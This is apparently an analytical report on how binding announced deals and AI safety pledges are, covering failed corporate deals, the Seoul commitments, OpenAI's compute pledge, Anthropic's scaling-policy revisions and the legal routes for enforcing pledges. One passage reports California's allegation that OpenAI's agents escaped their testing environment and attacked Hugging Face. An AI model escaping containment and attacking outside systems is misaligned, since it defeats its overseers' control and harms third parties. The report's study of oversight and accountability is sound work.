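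After Core Scientific's shareholders voted down CoreWeave's takeover offer, their shares traded that day at 37% more than the offer would have been worth. Bloomberg's *Core Scientific Investors Spurn CoreWeave Takeover in Vote* (2025) reported Core Scientific at $22.02 a share after the result and CoreWeave at $130.47, down 6.8%. The offer was 0.1235 CoreWeave shares for each Core Scientific share, or $16.11 at that price.

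### Disney and OpenAI

The Disney deal sounded firmer than it was. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a "landmark agreement" that included a three-year license letting people make short videos of more than 200 Disney characters in Sora, its video app. Disney would also buy $1 billion of OpenAI shares, receive warrants to buy more, and become a major customer. The companies explained only in the sixth paragraph that the transaction was "subject to the negotiation of definitive agreements" and to board approvals.

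When an analyst asked about the plan with OpenAI on February 2, 2026, Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, called it "a three-year agreement that we are getting paid for", according to the transcript of Disney's *Q1 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). Disney was to be paid entirely in warrants rather than a cash license fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). It is unclear whether the companies had signed any part of the license by then, and an executive's use of the present tense is not good evidence that they had.

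Seven weeks later, OpenAI shut down Sora. Disney and OpenAI staff had a working meeting on the evening of Monday, March 23, and the Disney team learned of the decision 30 minutes after it ended. OpenAI told the public the next day. The transaction had never closed and no money had changed hands, according to people who spoke to CGTN (2026). According to the same report, OpenAI wanted out because Sora used a great deal of computing power, which left less for other teams. Disney's money was also a weak reason to stay, since OpenAI had announced a $110 billion funding round in February, more than a hundred times what Disney had offered.

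Disney told TheWrap it respected the decision, which suggests it did not plan to sue. A claim would have been difficult anyway. In the SIGA case, the company that had to pay damages had kept the product and demanded a much higher price for it, whereas OpenAI stopped offering Sora to anyone. Michael Traube, a lawyer quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown*, thought OpenAI had not even been obliged to warn Disney.

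Disney probably lost mainly time, since Iger had hoped Sora would bring short videos to Disney+ sooner. In November 2026 Disney signed a multi-year deal with Adobe for AI models trained on Disney characters (Constantin, 2026, *Adobe becomes Disney's AI partner to build models on its characters*). That deal covers some of the same characters but also extends to Disney's film studio and ESPN, so it is more a new project than a replacement for Sora.

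### The Abilene expansion

The contract for OpenAI's campus in Abilene remained in force, but a plan to enlarge the site failed. From mid-2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Crusoe discussed raising the site's power from about 1.2 gigawatts to roughly 2.0. They had reached only preliminary agreements to rent the extra space, according to Tom's Hardware.

Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (March 6, 2026) reported that the companies had dropped the expansion after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta was considering the space, and Nvidia had helped bring Meta and Crusoe together. Nvidia had also reportedly paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit (Computing's *Oracle and OpenAI Texas AI datacentre expansion stalls amid financing concerns*, 2026).

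Oracle responded three days later that reports about Abilene were "false and incorrect". It said two buildings were running and it had completed the leases for its separate 4.5-gigawatt commitment to OpenAI. But Tom's Hardware (2026) pointed out that none of this addressed whether the companies had dropped the expansion. Both accounts could be accurate, because Bloomberg was describing the expansion and Oracle was mostly defending the buildings it had already leased. Headlines that said the Stargate data center itself was canceled had confused the expansion with those buildings.

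On March 27, Crusoe confirmed that Microsoft would take over the project, which OpenAI had declined to pursue, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The public waited three weeks after the first press report for a clear statement from one of the companies. It is not known when OpenAI made its decision.

Reports of the lost expansion's size ranged from 600 to about 800 megawatts, probably because some counted only IT power and others counted total site power. At the ratio in Abilene's existing buildings (147 ÷ 103), 600 megawatts of IT power would require about 860 in total. Shih (2026), in *OpenAI, Oracle Cloud stop expanding further on Stargate data centre*, gave Microsoft's reported lease as 700 megawatts, so Crusoe seems to have found a tenant for most or all of the space. The companies have not disclosed any financial losses.

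### Stargate UK

Stargate UK had the weakest promise of the five, since OpenAI had said in September 2025 only that it would explore the plan. According to Quinn's *OpenAI Pauses Plans for Stargate UK*, Nscale's first 8,000 chips, meant for north-east England, were due in the first quarter of 2026, and the total could later have grown to 31,000. The plan was based on a memorandum of understanding with the British government, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*.

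At Abilene's density, the first 8,000 would have needed only about 16 megawatts of IT power. Even the full 31,000 would have filled less than two-thirds of one Abilene building.

On April 9, 2026, nine days after the first quarter ended, OpenAI said it was pausing Stargate UK. It said it would move ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Politico first reported the pause. British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, so energy prices alone do not easily explain the change. Bloomberg linked the pause to OpenAI's effort to rein in spending before going public.

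OpenAI gave no restart date. "Delayed" is accurate as long as OpenAI says it is still exploring the project, but a delay with no new date can last indefinitely. Anyone forecasting British computing capacity should therefore leave these chips out until OpenAI signs a contract for them. Nscale lost a prospective customer, and The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) called the pause a significant setback for the government's AI Growth Zones, areas it has chosen for data centers. Neither Nscale nor the government had a published contract under which it could claim compensation.

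### Three explanations for the failures

No damages or exit fees are publicly known in any of the five cases. The table lists the cases from the most binding document to the least.

| Deal | Document behind it | What broke it | Outcome | Who lost | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave and Core Scientific | Signed merger agreement | Shareholders voted no | Canceled | CoreWeave's shares fell 6.8% | Same day, 115 days after the announcement |
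| GM and Nikola | Signed share agreement | Fraud allegations, then a missed closing date | Replaced by a non-binding memorandum | Nikola's shareholders | Same day, 83 days after the announcement |
| Disney and OpenAI | Announced agreement, with contracts still to negotiate | OpenAI closed Sora | Canceled | Disney lost time | One day after Disney, 103 days after the announcement |
| Abilene expansion | Preliminary rental agreements | Financing and OpenAI's changing needs | Canceled for OpenAI; Microsoft took the space | No known loss | Press report, confirmed three weeks later |
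| Stargate UK | Memorandum with the government | Energy costs and regulation, by OpenAI's account | Delayed, with no new date | Nscale lost a prospective customer | Press report, about seven months after the announcement |

Weak legal form could explain only three of the five cases. CoreWeave and GM both had signed contracts, and neither got the deal it had announced. Microsoft and OpenAI, by contrast, turned a memorandum they had openly called non-binding into a definitive agreement within seven weeks.

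Legal form had more effect on how the deals ended. CoreWeave's merger went to a vote on a publicly known date, and a filing reported the result within hours. GM and Nikola had to keep to their contract until December or agree to change it, while OpenAI could drop the Disney plan in an evening.

Unmet conditions almost completely explain why the Core Scientific deal failed. They only partly explain what happened with Nikola, because the companies did not say which condition held up the closing, and the fraud allegations gave GM a good reason to let the date pass. OpenAI's "right conditions" in Britain differ from conditions in a contract, such as a shareholder vote whose result anyone can check, because OpenAI alone decides whether British energy has become cheap enough.

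A change in one party's interests fits every case except Core Scientific, whose shareholders had not agreed to anything before they voted. But any company that walks away from a deal must have come to prefer walking away, so this explanation helps only if the change was visible beforehand. OpenAI gave at least a hint in February 2026, when it told investors a lower figure for its total computing spending, though over a shorter period. Between early March and early April, news broke that it had given up the Abilene expansion, closed Sora and paused Stargate UK. These three decisions are probably best read as one round of cost-cutting, so the five cases are closer to three independent ones.

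The explanations work better together. In four of the cases, a change in interests gave one side a reason to leave, and it could do so cheaply because the contract was unsigned or the deal had not closed. Where leaving is expensive, the same change might have much less effect. For example, if Anthropic came to regret its take-or-pay contract with Google, it would still owe the minimum payment.

### Share prices and completion rates

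Share prices can show how likely investors think a deal is to close. Before the vote, Core Scientific traded at about $20.77 a share, while the CoreWeave stock offered for each share was worth about $17.29 (working back from the price changes that Bloomberg reported). Investors do not normally pay more for a share than they expect to get for it, so most must have expected the deal to fail or CoreWeave to raise its offer.

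A rough probability follows if the price before the vote was an average of the two possible results, weighted by their chances. Write p for the chance of completion and take $22.02, the price after the vote, as the value without a deal:

20.77 = p × 17.29 + (1 − p) × 22.02

This gives p = 1.25 ÷ 4.73, or about 26%. The estimate ignores the chance of a better offer, and other news may have moved both share prices that day. Still, this signed, board-approved contract was visibly at serious risk of failing before the vote.

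Nikola's share price was a much worse guide. It rose by nearly 40% on the morning of the announcement (Morris, 2020, *Nikola stock surges 40% on General Motors partnership news*). GM's $2 billion for 11% implied that the existing shares were worth about $16 billion. If that was near the market price, the rise added roughly $6 billion, which is more than the savings Nikola expected from the deal, most of which would have taken ten years to arrive. Investors were either treating the deal as nearly certain or paying for something else, perhaps the "massive jolt of credibility" that Fortune (2020) said it gave Nikola. The 21% fall in November probably understates what the deal had been worth to investors, because they had already had nearly three months to lose confidence in it after the fraud allegations.

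Two share prices and five failures are not enough to establish how markets usually react to non-binding announcements or how often announced deals fail. Signed takeovers of US public companies are fairly easy to count because dated filings mark their start and end, and most of them close. Letters of intent are much harder to count because most leave no such filings. The completion rate for signed takeovers is therefore a poor guide to whether a letter of intent to build a data center will be carried out.

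Counting deals from news stories would exaggerate the failure rate, because a collapsed deal attracts more coverage than one that closes on schedule. Suppose 20 of 100 announced deals fail, and the press writes prominent stories about 16 of the failures but only 8 of the 80 completions. Readers might conclude that two-thirds of deals fail, when the true figure is one in five. A fair count would start from every deal announced in a given period, before anyone knew the results, and record the legal form of each. SynMax did the first part of this in its test of data-center opening dates.

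### Warning signs

A missed deadline with no new date set is the best-supported warning sign. GM and Nikola failed to close their deal by September 30, 2020, and it collapsed two months later. The British chips had not arrived by the end of March 2026. Lateness alone is weaker evidence, since Abilene's fourth building opened about two months late.

A deal can also fail if one party shuts down the product it depends on. Disney's license was of little use without Sora, and OpenAI could close Sora without Disney's consent. According to CGTN, OpenAI's executives had been debating the app's future for some time. Outsiders could not see that debate, but they could tell on the day of the announcement that the deal depended on Sora.

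An observer of a signed deal needs to check what is still unsettled and when each side may leave. GM gained bargaining power as December 3 approached, because it could soon leave without penalty. In an all-share takeover, the observer can also multiply the exchange ratio by the buyer's share price to find what the offer is worth per share. If the target's shares trade well above that value, as Core Scientific's did, its shareholders probably want more.

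When a company denies a report, observers should compare the denial with what the report claimed. Oracle defended 4.5 gigawatts of leases that Bloomberg had not said were canceled, and did not mention the expansion. Until Crusoe named the new tenant, that omission was a reason to keep treating the expansion as doubtful, though it was not proof.

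## Judging how firm a safety pledge is

Safety pledges seldom involve a partner who would notice if the company dropped them. Disney soon knew that its deal with OpenAI was over because its own staff were working on it. But when an AI company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities, or to stop training if the risks grow too large, it makes the promise to a government or the public, and neither can usually see inside the company.

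The six questions for contracts still apply, though "how much" often becomes "what exactly". Some of the answers hardly vary, because nobody could sue over most safety pledges and the company is free to drop them. Three more questions help to separate the firmer pledges from the rest:

1. Is there a date?
2. Can outsiders see whether the company did it?
3. Who may change the text?

A promise to publish a test report by March 1 does well on the first two questions, while a promise to "prioritize safety" does badly on both because no observer could catch the company breaking it. The third question matters because a company that controls the wording can remove a promise shortly before having to act on it.

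### The main kinds of pledge

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises at the White House, such as testing models before release and investing in cybersecurity. The companies meant the promises to last until laws covered the same issues. Ten months later, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul ("frontier" means the most capable models). The Seoul text repeats most of the White House list and adds that each company will publish a safety framework stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

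Companies' own safety frameworks are usually more specific than their pledges to governments. But the company writes the framework, judges whether it has complied, and can revise it.

Companies also promise resources, such as a share of their staff or computing power for safety research. These promises are hard for outsiders to check, even though they contain numbers, because only the company has the records. Promises to pause or delay are often the hardest to keep, because competitors carry on in the meantime. They also tend to depend on a trigger that the company itself measures.

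### What the Seoul text promises

The strongest sentence is in paragraph IV of the commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. In the extreme case, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below set thresholds. "Commit" is a firm verb, and the promise covers building a model as well as releasing it. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitment to halt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

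The companies set the thresholds themselves, though. They should do this "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and explain how they decided. Infosecurity Magazine made this sound firmer by reporting that the companies had agreed to coordinate with governments and others to define the thresholds. Each company also judges its own models, because it may continue "only if they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough. A company that set very high thresholds, or was optimistic about its safeguards, might never have to stop.

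The text also allows companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to "evolve in the future" if the companies publish the changes and their reasons. That range includes paragraph IV, so a company could argue that it may revise even its promise not to develop a dangerous model. On a narrower reading, a company may change its methods but must still manage the risks effectively, which is the outcome paragraph IV serves. Nobody is responsible for deciding which reading is correct.

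Companies promise to be transparent with the public except where this would increase risk, or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments, so officials may be able to check claims that journalists cannot.

The promise to publish a framework was much easier to test. It was due by the AI summit in France in February 2025, and anyone could check whether the document had appeared. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update on February 7, 2025 that added signatories, so companies were still joining shortly before the deadline. The same text contains one promise with a date and a visible result, and a far more important one with neither. An observer should classify the two separately instead of calling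 the whole document firm or weak.

### Exceptions for competitors

The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do. A company that could not keep a model's risks below its threshold would have to stop even if every rival carried on.

Some company frameworks contain such exceptions. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Some commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) apply only when the company "can be confident" that other relevant developers are taking similar measures.

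The difference matters most when nobody knows what a rival is doing. Suppose two companies are each considering a costly safeguard while a third keeps its practices secret. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the safeguard stays in place until the third company releases something dangerous, which outsiders have some chance of noticing. Under a clause like Anthropic's, the safeguard may never become a commitment, because the company can't be confident about the third company's practices. In both cases, the company that made the promise decides whether the condition has been met.

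### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

The pledge named a recipient, a share and a period, which is more than most safety pledges contain. But OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured, so outsiders could not work out what 20% came to. The pledge also covered only computing power "secured by that date", so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more. If, for illustration, the total tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 6.7% of the total after one year and 2.2% after two.

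In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team about ten months into the four years. Leike complained publicly about a shortage of computing power. Citing half a dozen sources, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company had never delivered what it pledged. Managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total use never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment.

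A later estimate, from a New Yorker investigation, put the team's share even lower, at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That figure is second-hand, and it is unclear what total the percentage is measured against. At the invented growth rate above, a fixed 20% of the 2023 amount would still have been about 8% of the total after ten months, so 1% to 2% would have fallen well short even on the narrow reading.

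US senators asked OpenAI in 2024 whether it planned to honor the pledge. OpenAI answered that it had promised to devote at least a fifth of the computing power it had secured to AI safety over "a multi-year period". That wording is looser than the original because "AI safety" covers much more than one team's work and "multi-year" sets no end date. There was also no figure in that sentence for how much computing power safety researchers had received.

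Based on the reported evidence, OpenAI did not give the superalignment team what most people thought it had promised. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke the literal promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and the company could count other safety work toward the total. To settle the question, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much compute safety research has used since then. A company that wants credit for a promise like this could publish the first number when it makes the promise.

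### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original explanation that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's progress outpaced its safety procedures.

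Version 3.0 removed that promise in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes what replaced it. The wording below comes from version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026.

| Subject | Before 2026 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | No promise to pause regardless of competitors |
| Strictest safeguards | Anthropic would adopt them whatever rivals did | Recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally |
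| Existing safeguards | ASL-3 protections in place | "We will maintain or improve" them |
| Plans | No public roadmap required | A roadmap of public goals, "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also Risk Reports that assess overall risk, with some outside review |

The safeguards that Anthropic now only recommends to the industry include RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to keep very capable attackers from stealing a model.

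Anthropic's main reason is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

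The article *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much. Others object that if Anthropic had always meant the pause to depend on its rivals, it could have written that in 2023. Anthropic now says it adopted the old policy "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which supports this objection.

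Whether this was a breach depends on how one reads Anthropic's promise. Anthropic called the policy a living document, so readers knew it might change. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic kept training after passing a threshold that required a pause. But a promise to pause is only useful when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected that situation. Anthropic could make the change without any outsider's consent, whereas the other party to a contract could have refused it or asked for something in return.

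The new policy is firmer in some respects. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. The roadmap goals are also easier to check than the old pause. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The target date was January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on October 6, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

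That goal had a date, a test and a published result, although Anthropic called it non-binding. The result is reasonable evidence of follow-through, but because Anthropic chose the test and assessed its own performance, it is weaker evidence than a result confirmed by an outside reviewer.

Anthropic has also revised the policy more often. It issued four versions in the 29 months before version 3.0, then five, including version 3.0, between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Not every revision weakens a promise, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a marked-up comparison with each recent version. But the contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and to redaction and review. A reader who relies on a summary from February may already have the wrong thresholds.

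The current wording also varies within a single table. Anthropic says it "will" maintain its ASL-3 protections, while it "expects" to keep meeting its recommendations for basic weapons risks but cannot guarantee it. An observer can rank these promises by comparing their verbs, as with Nvidia's three investments.

### What Amodei announced in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed new laws and described what the company was already doing voluntarily. Amodei (2026) called these voluntary actions "first steps" which "we hope to formalize over time". Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, still listed version 3.4 from July as current. The announcements were therefore statements by the chief executive that Anthropic had not yet written into its framework.

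The six-week delay in the essay applies to pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of building a model. The pause on releases is separate and has no end date. The two are easy to confuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six-week delay as a pause on releasing the company's latest model. Nolan (2026) did much the same in the headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, but described a delay in training in the article itself.

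| Question | Training delay | Pause on general release | 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly? | Start pretraining the next model at least six weeks late | Hold back new frontier models from general release | Keep each new frontier model out of research on making AI more capable |
| On what conditions? | Longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January | Until its misuse filters improve | Only for models that advance the frontier |
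| Is there a date? | January 2027 at the earliest | No | 14 days after training ends |
| Can outsiders see it? | Hardly | They can see a release, but not whether the filters are good enough | Not without inside access |
| Who may change it? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, which calls it an experiment |
| Classification | A decision already in effect | An open-ended pause already in effect | A trial of a future practice |

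#### The training delay

The delay is the firmest of the three because Amodei described something Anthropic had already done. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that Anthropic had pushed pretraining back from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks". The stated purpose was to improve alignment (roughly, making the model's behavior match what people intend) and to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

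Outsiders can't measure a delay without knowing the original date. If Anthropic had planned to start on November 20 and started on January 4, the delay would be 45 days. If it had never expected to be ready before December 14, the real delay would be 21 days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so serious that somebody would report it.

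The best confirmation would be an internal schedule from before the decision and a record of when training began. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio "employee-like access", so they might be able to check both. A delayed launch of the next model would be weak evidence, because models are often late for ordinary reasons.

It would also help to know how much the delay hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to do much commercial harm. Nolan reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work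 and was moving more than 100 others. Those moves would be fairly good evidence that the company was using the time for its stated purpose, if the evaluators or staff confirmed them.

#### The pause on general release

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The company had found them "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

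If Anthropic put a new frontier model on general sale the next day without explanation, outsiders would know that the pause had ended but not whether the filters had improved enough, because Amodei's description gave no passing score. Anthropic could also offer a model to selected customers without making a "general release". The most useful evidence would be test results for the old and new filters, published before or alongside the next general release and preferably checked by an outside group. A few months without a new model would prove little, since companies sometimes go that long between releases.

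#### The 14-day wait

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes a pledge that Anthropic "will adopt, as an experiment" a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones.

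The two-week wait is exact, but several terms around it are vague. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and when training has finished, and the same coding work might help both safety and capabilities research. To confirm the wait, an evaluator would need the date training ended and the model's usage logs for the next two weeks. If training ended on March 1, for example, there should be no capabilities research in the logs before March 15. This would confirm that Anthropic waited once, but not that it had adopted the practice permanently.

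#### Firmness and size

A firm promise can still have a small effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research would continue during it. Lifland thought the model behind this estimate somewhat underestimated the delay. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

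Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used a model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland also published, so their estimate is not independent of Lifland's. Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally, multiplied 14 days by six more generations of models and got a delay of 84 days, which he considered hopelessly inadequate.

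By Lifland's figures, the promise that is easier to abandon would have a larger effect than the delay already under way. An observer should therefore record separately how firm a pledge is and how much effect it would have.

### How flexible a pledge should be

Companies have good reasons not to fix every detail in advance. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. A rule from 2023 could require the wrong test and take staff away from a more serious danger. A separate and more controversial argument concerns competition. An Anthropic board member argued against "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Semafor reports, and an executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

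The critics answer that a company will find it easiest to believe such arguments when keeping the promise would hurt it most. If it can change a rule at any time, outsiders are relying on its judgment, and the rule adds little. In an extreme example, Amodei wrote in his essay that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This may be sincere, but the condition is the company's own belief, so no outsider could tell when it had been met.

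In 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a training run, though no published rule is known to have required the delay. It also kept Amodei's September commitment to embedded evaluators, who had begun work by the end of November. Those actions count against the view that a company with flexible rules will do only what suits its business. But Anthropic chose how long the delay would last and the standard for ending it, and the old promise was meant to take away at least some of that choice.

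A company can limit how it revises a pledge without ruling out revisions. It could promise that any weaker rule will take effect only 90 days after it publishes the change, so that it could still correct a bad test but couldn't drop a pause in the week the pause applied. It could also let an outside body decide whether competitors have comparable safeguards, or allow stricter rules to take effect immediately but require independent approval for looser ones. Each of these limits would give outsiders a better answer to the question of who may change the text.

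## When a safety pledge can be enforced by law

A company can usually drop a voluntary commitment without breaking a contract, but it may break the law if it falsely says it is keeping the commitment. Regulators have long applied this rule to ordinary products. Newer laws in California, New York and the European Union also require the largest AI companies to manage severe risks and document how they do it. OpenAI has made some promises directly to two state attorneys general. A company that sells shares can also be liable for what it tells investors about safety.

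| Route | Who may act | What they must prove | Penalty | Use over AI safety by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal deception law | Federal Trade Commission | A material claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Demands for documents and testimony |
| State consumer law | Attorneys general; in many states, consumers too | Broadly similar, but varies by state | Varies; Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation | Suits against OpenAI by ten states |
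| California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | The company broke its own framework, misled the public about it, or failed to publish or report | Up to $1 million per violation | One public allegation, no known official action |
| New York's RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | Much the same as SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
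| EU AI Act | European Commission | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Power to fine began August 2, 2026 |
| OpenAI's undertakings | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | A breach of a specific undertaking | Mainly court orders | None known |
| Prospectus | Investors; the SEC | A material false or misleading statement | Investors' losses; SEC penalties | None known |

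### Deception law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator, has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it was material, meaning likely to affect which products they buy or how they use them. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

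Some safety pledges are much more exposed to this law than others. "We tested this model before release" is a claim about the past, and it is false if the company skipped the tests. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, as it is under securities law. A pledge is also more exposed if it influences which product people choose. Few people choose a chatbot because of a pledge like OpenAI's 20% for safety research, but many parents would choose one for its protections for children.

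A first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act usually leads to an order, and only breaking the order brings large fines. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled and accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices, which gave its voluntary promises about privacy legal force. It faced no large penalty until 2019, when it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had broken the order.

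The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, a person familiar with the investigation told Axios, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

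The request for marketing materials is the most relevant to safety pledges, because a deception case compares what a company told customers with what it did. But the FTC uses these demands only to gather evidence. It is not known to have filed a complaint against either company over safety, and it has made no public finding.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, on ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct".

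On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general accused the company of claiming ChatGPT was safe while it did these things. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports both sides' statements and notes that a similar legal approach had won $942 million from Meta.

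These nine suits mostly concern the safety of a consumer product, while California's suit is closer to the pledges companies make about dangerous models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI tools, as KQED reported. California opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). The state sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

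OpenAI does not dispute that the attack happened, but what it knew beforehand and what it had told people are contested. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If the state can prove both allegations, it will have a fairly strong argument that the assurances were misleading, but no court has yet decided the question.

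The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law. Under the unfair competition law, the state can seek up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 100,000 misled users as a violation, the maximum would be $250 million. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, because a company can endanger the public without saying anything about safety.

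### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026 and deals directly with safety frameworks, but the caption doesn't mention it. The law's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each of these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's risk thresholds, safeguards and use of outside testers.

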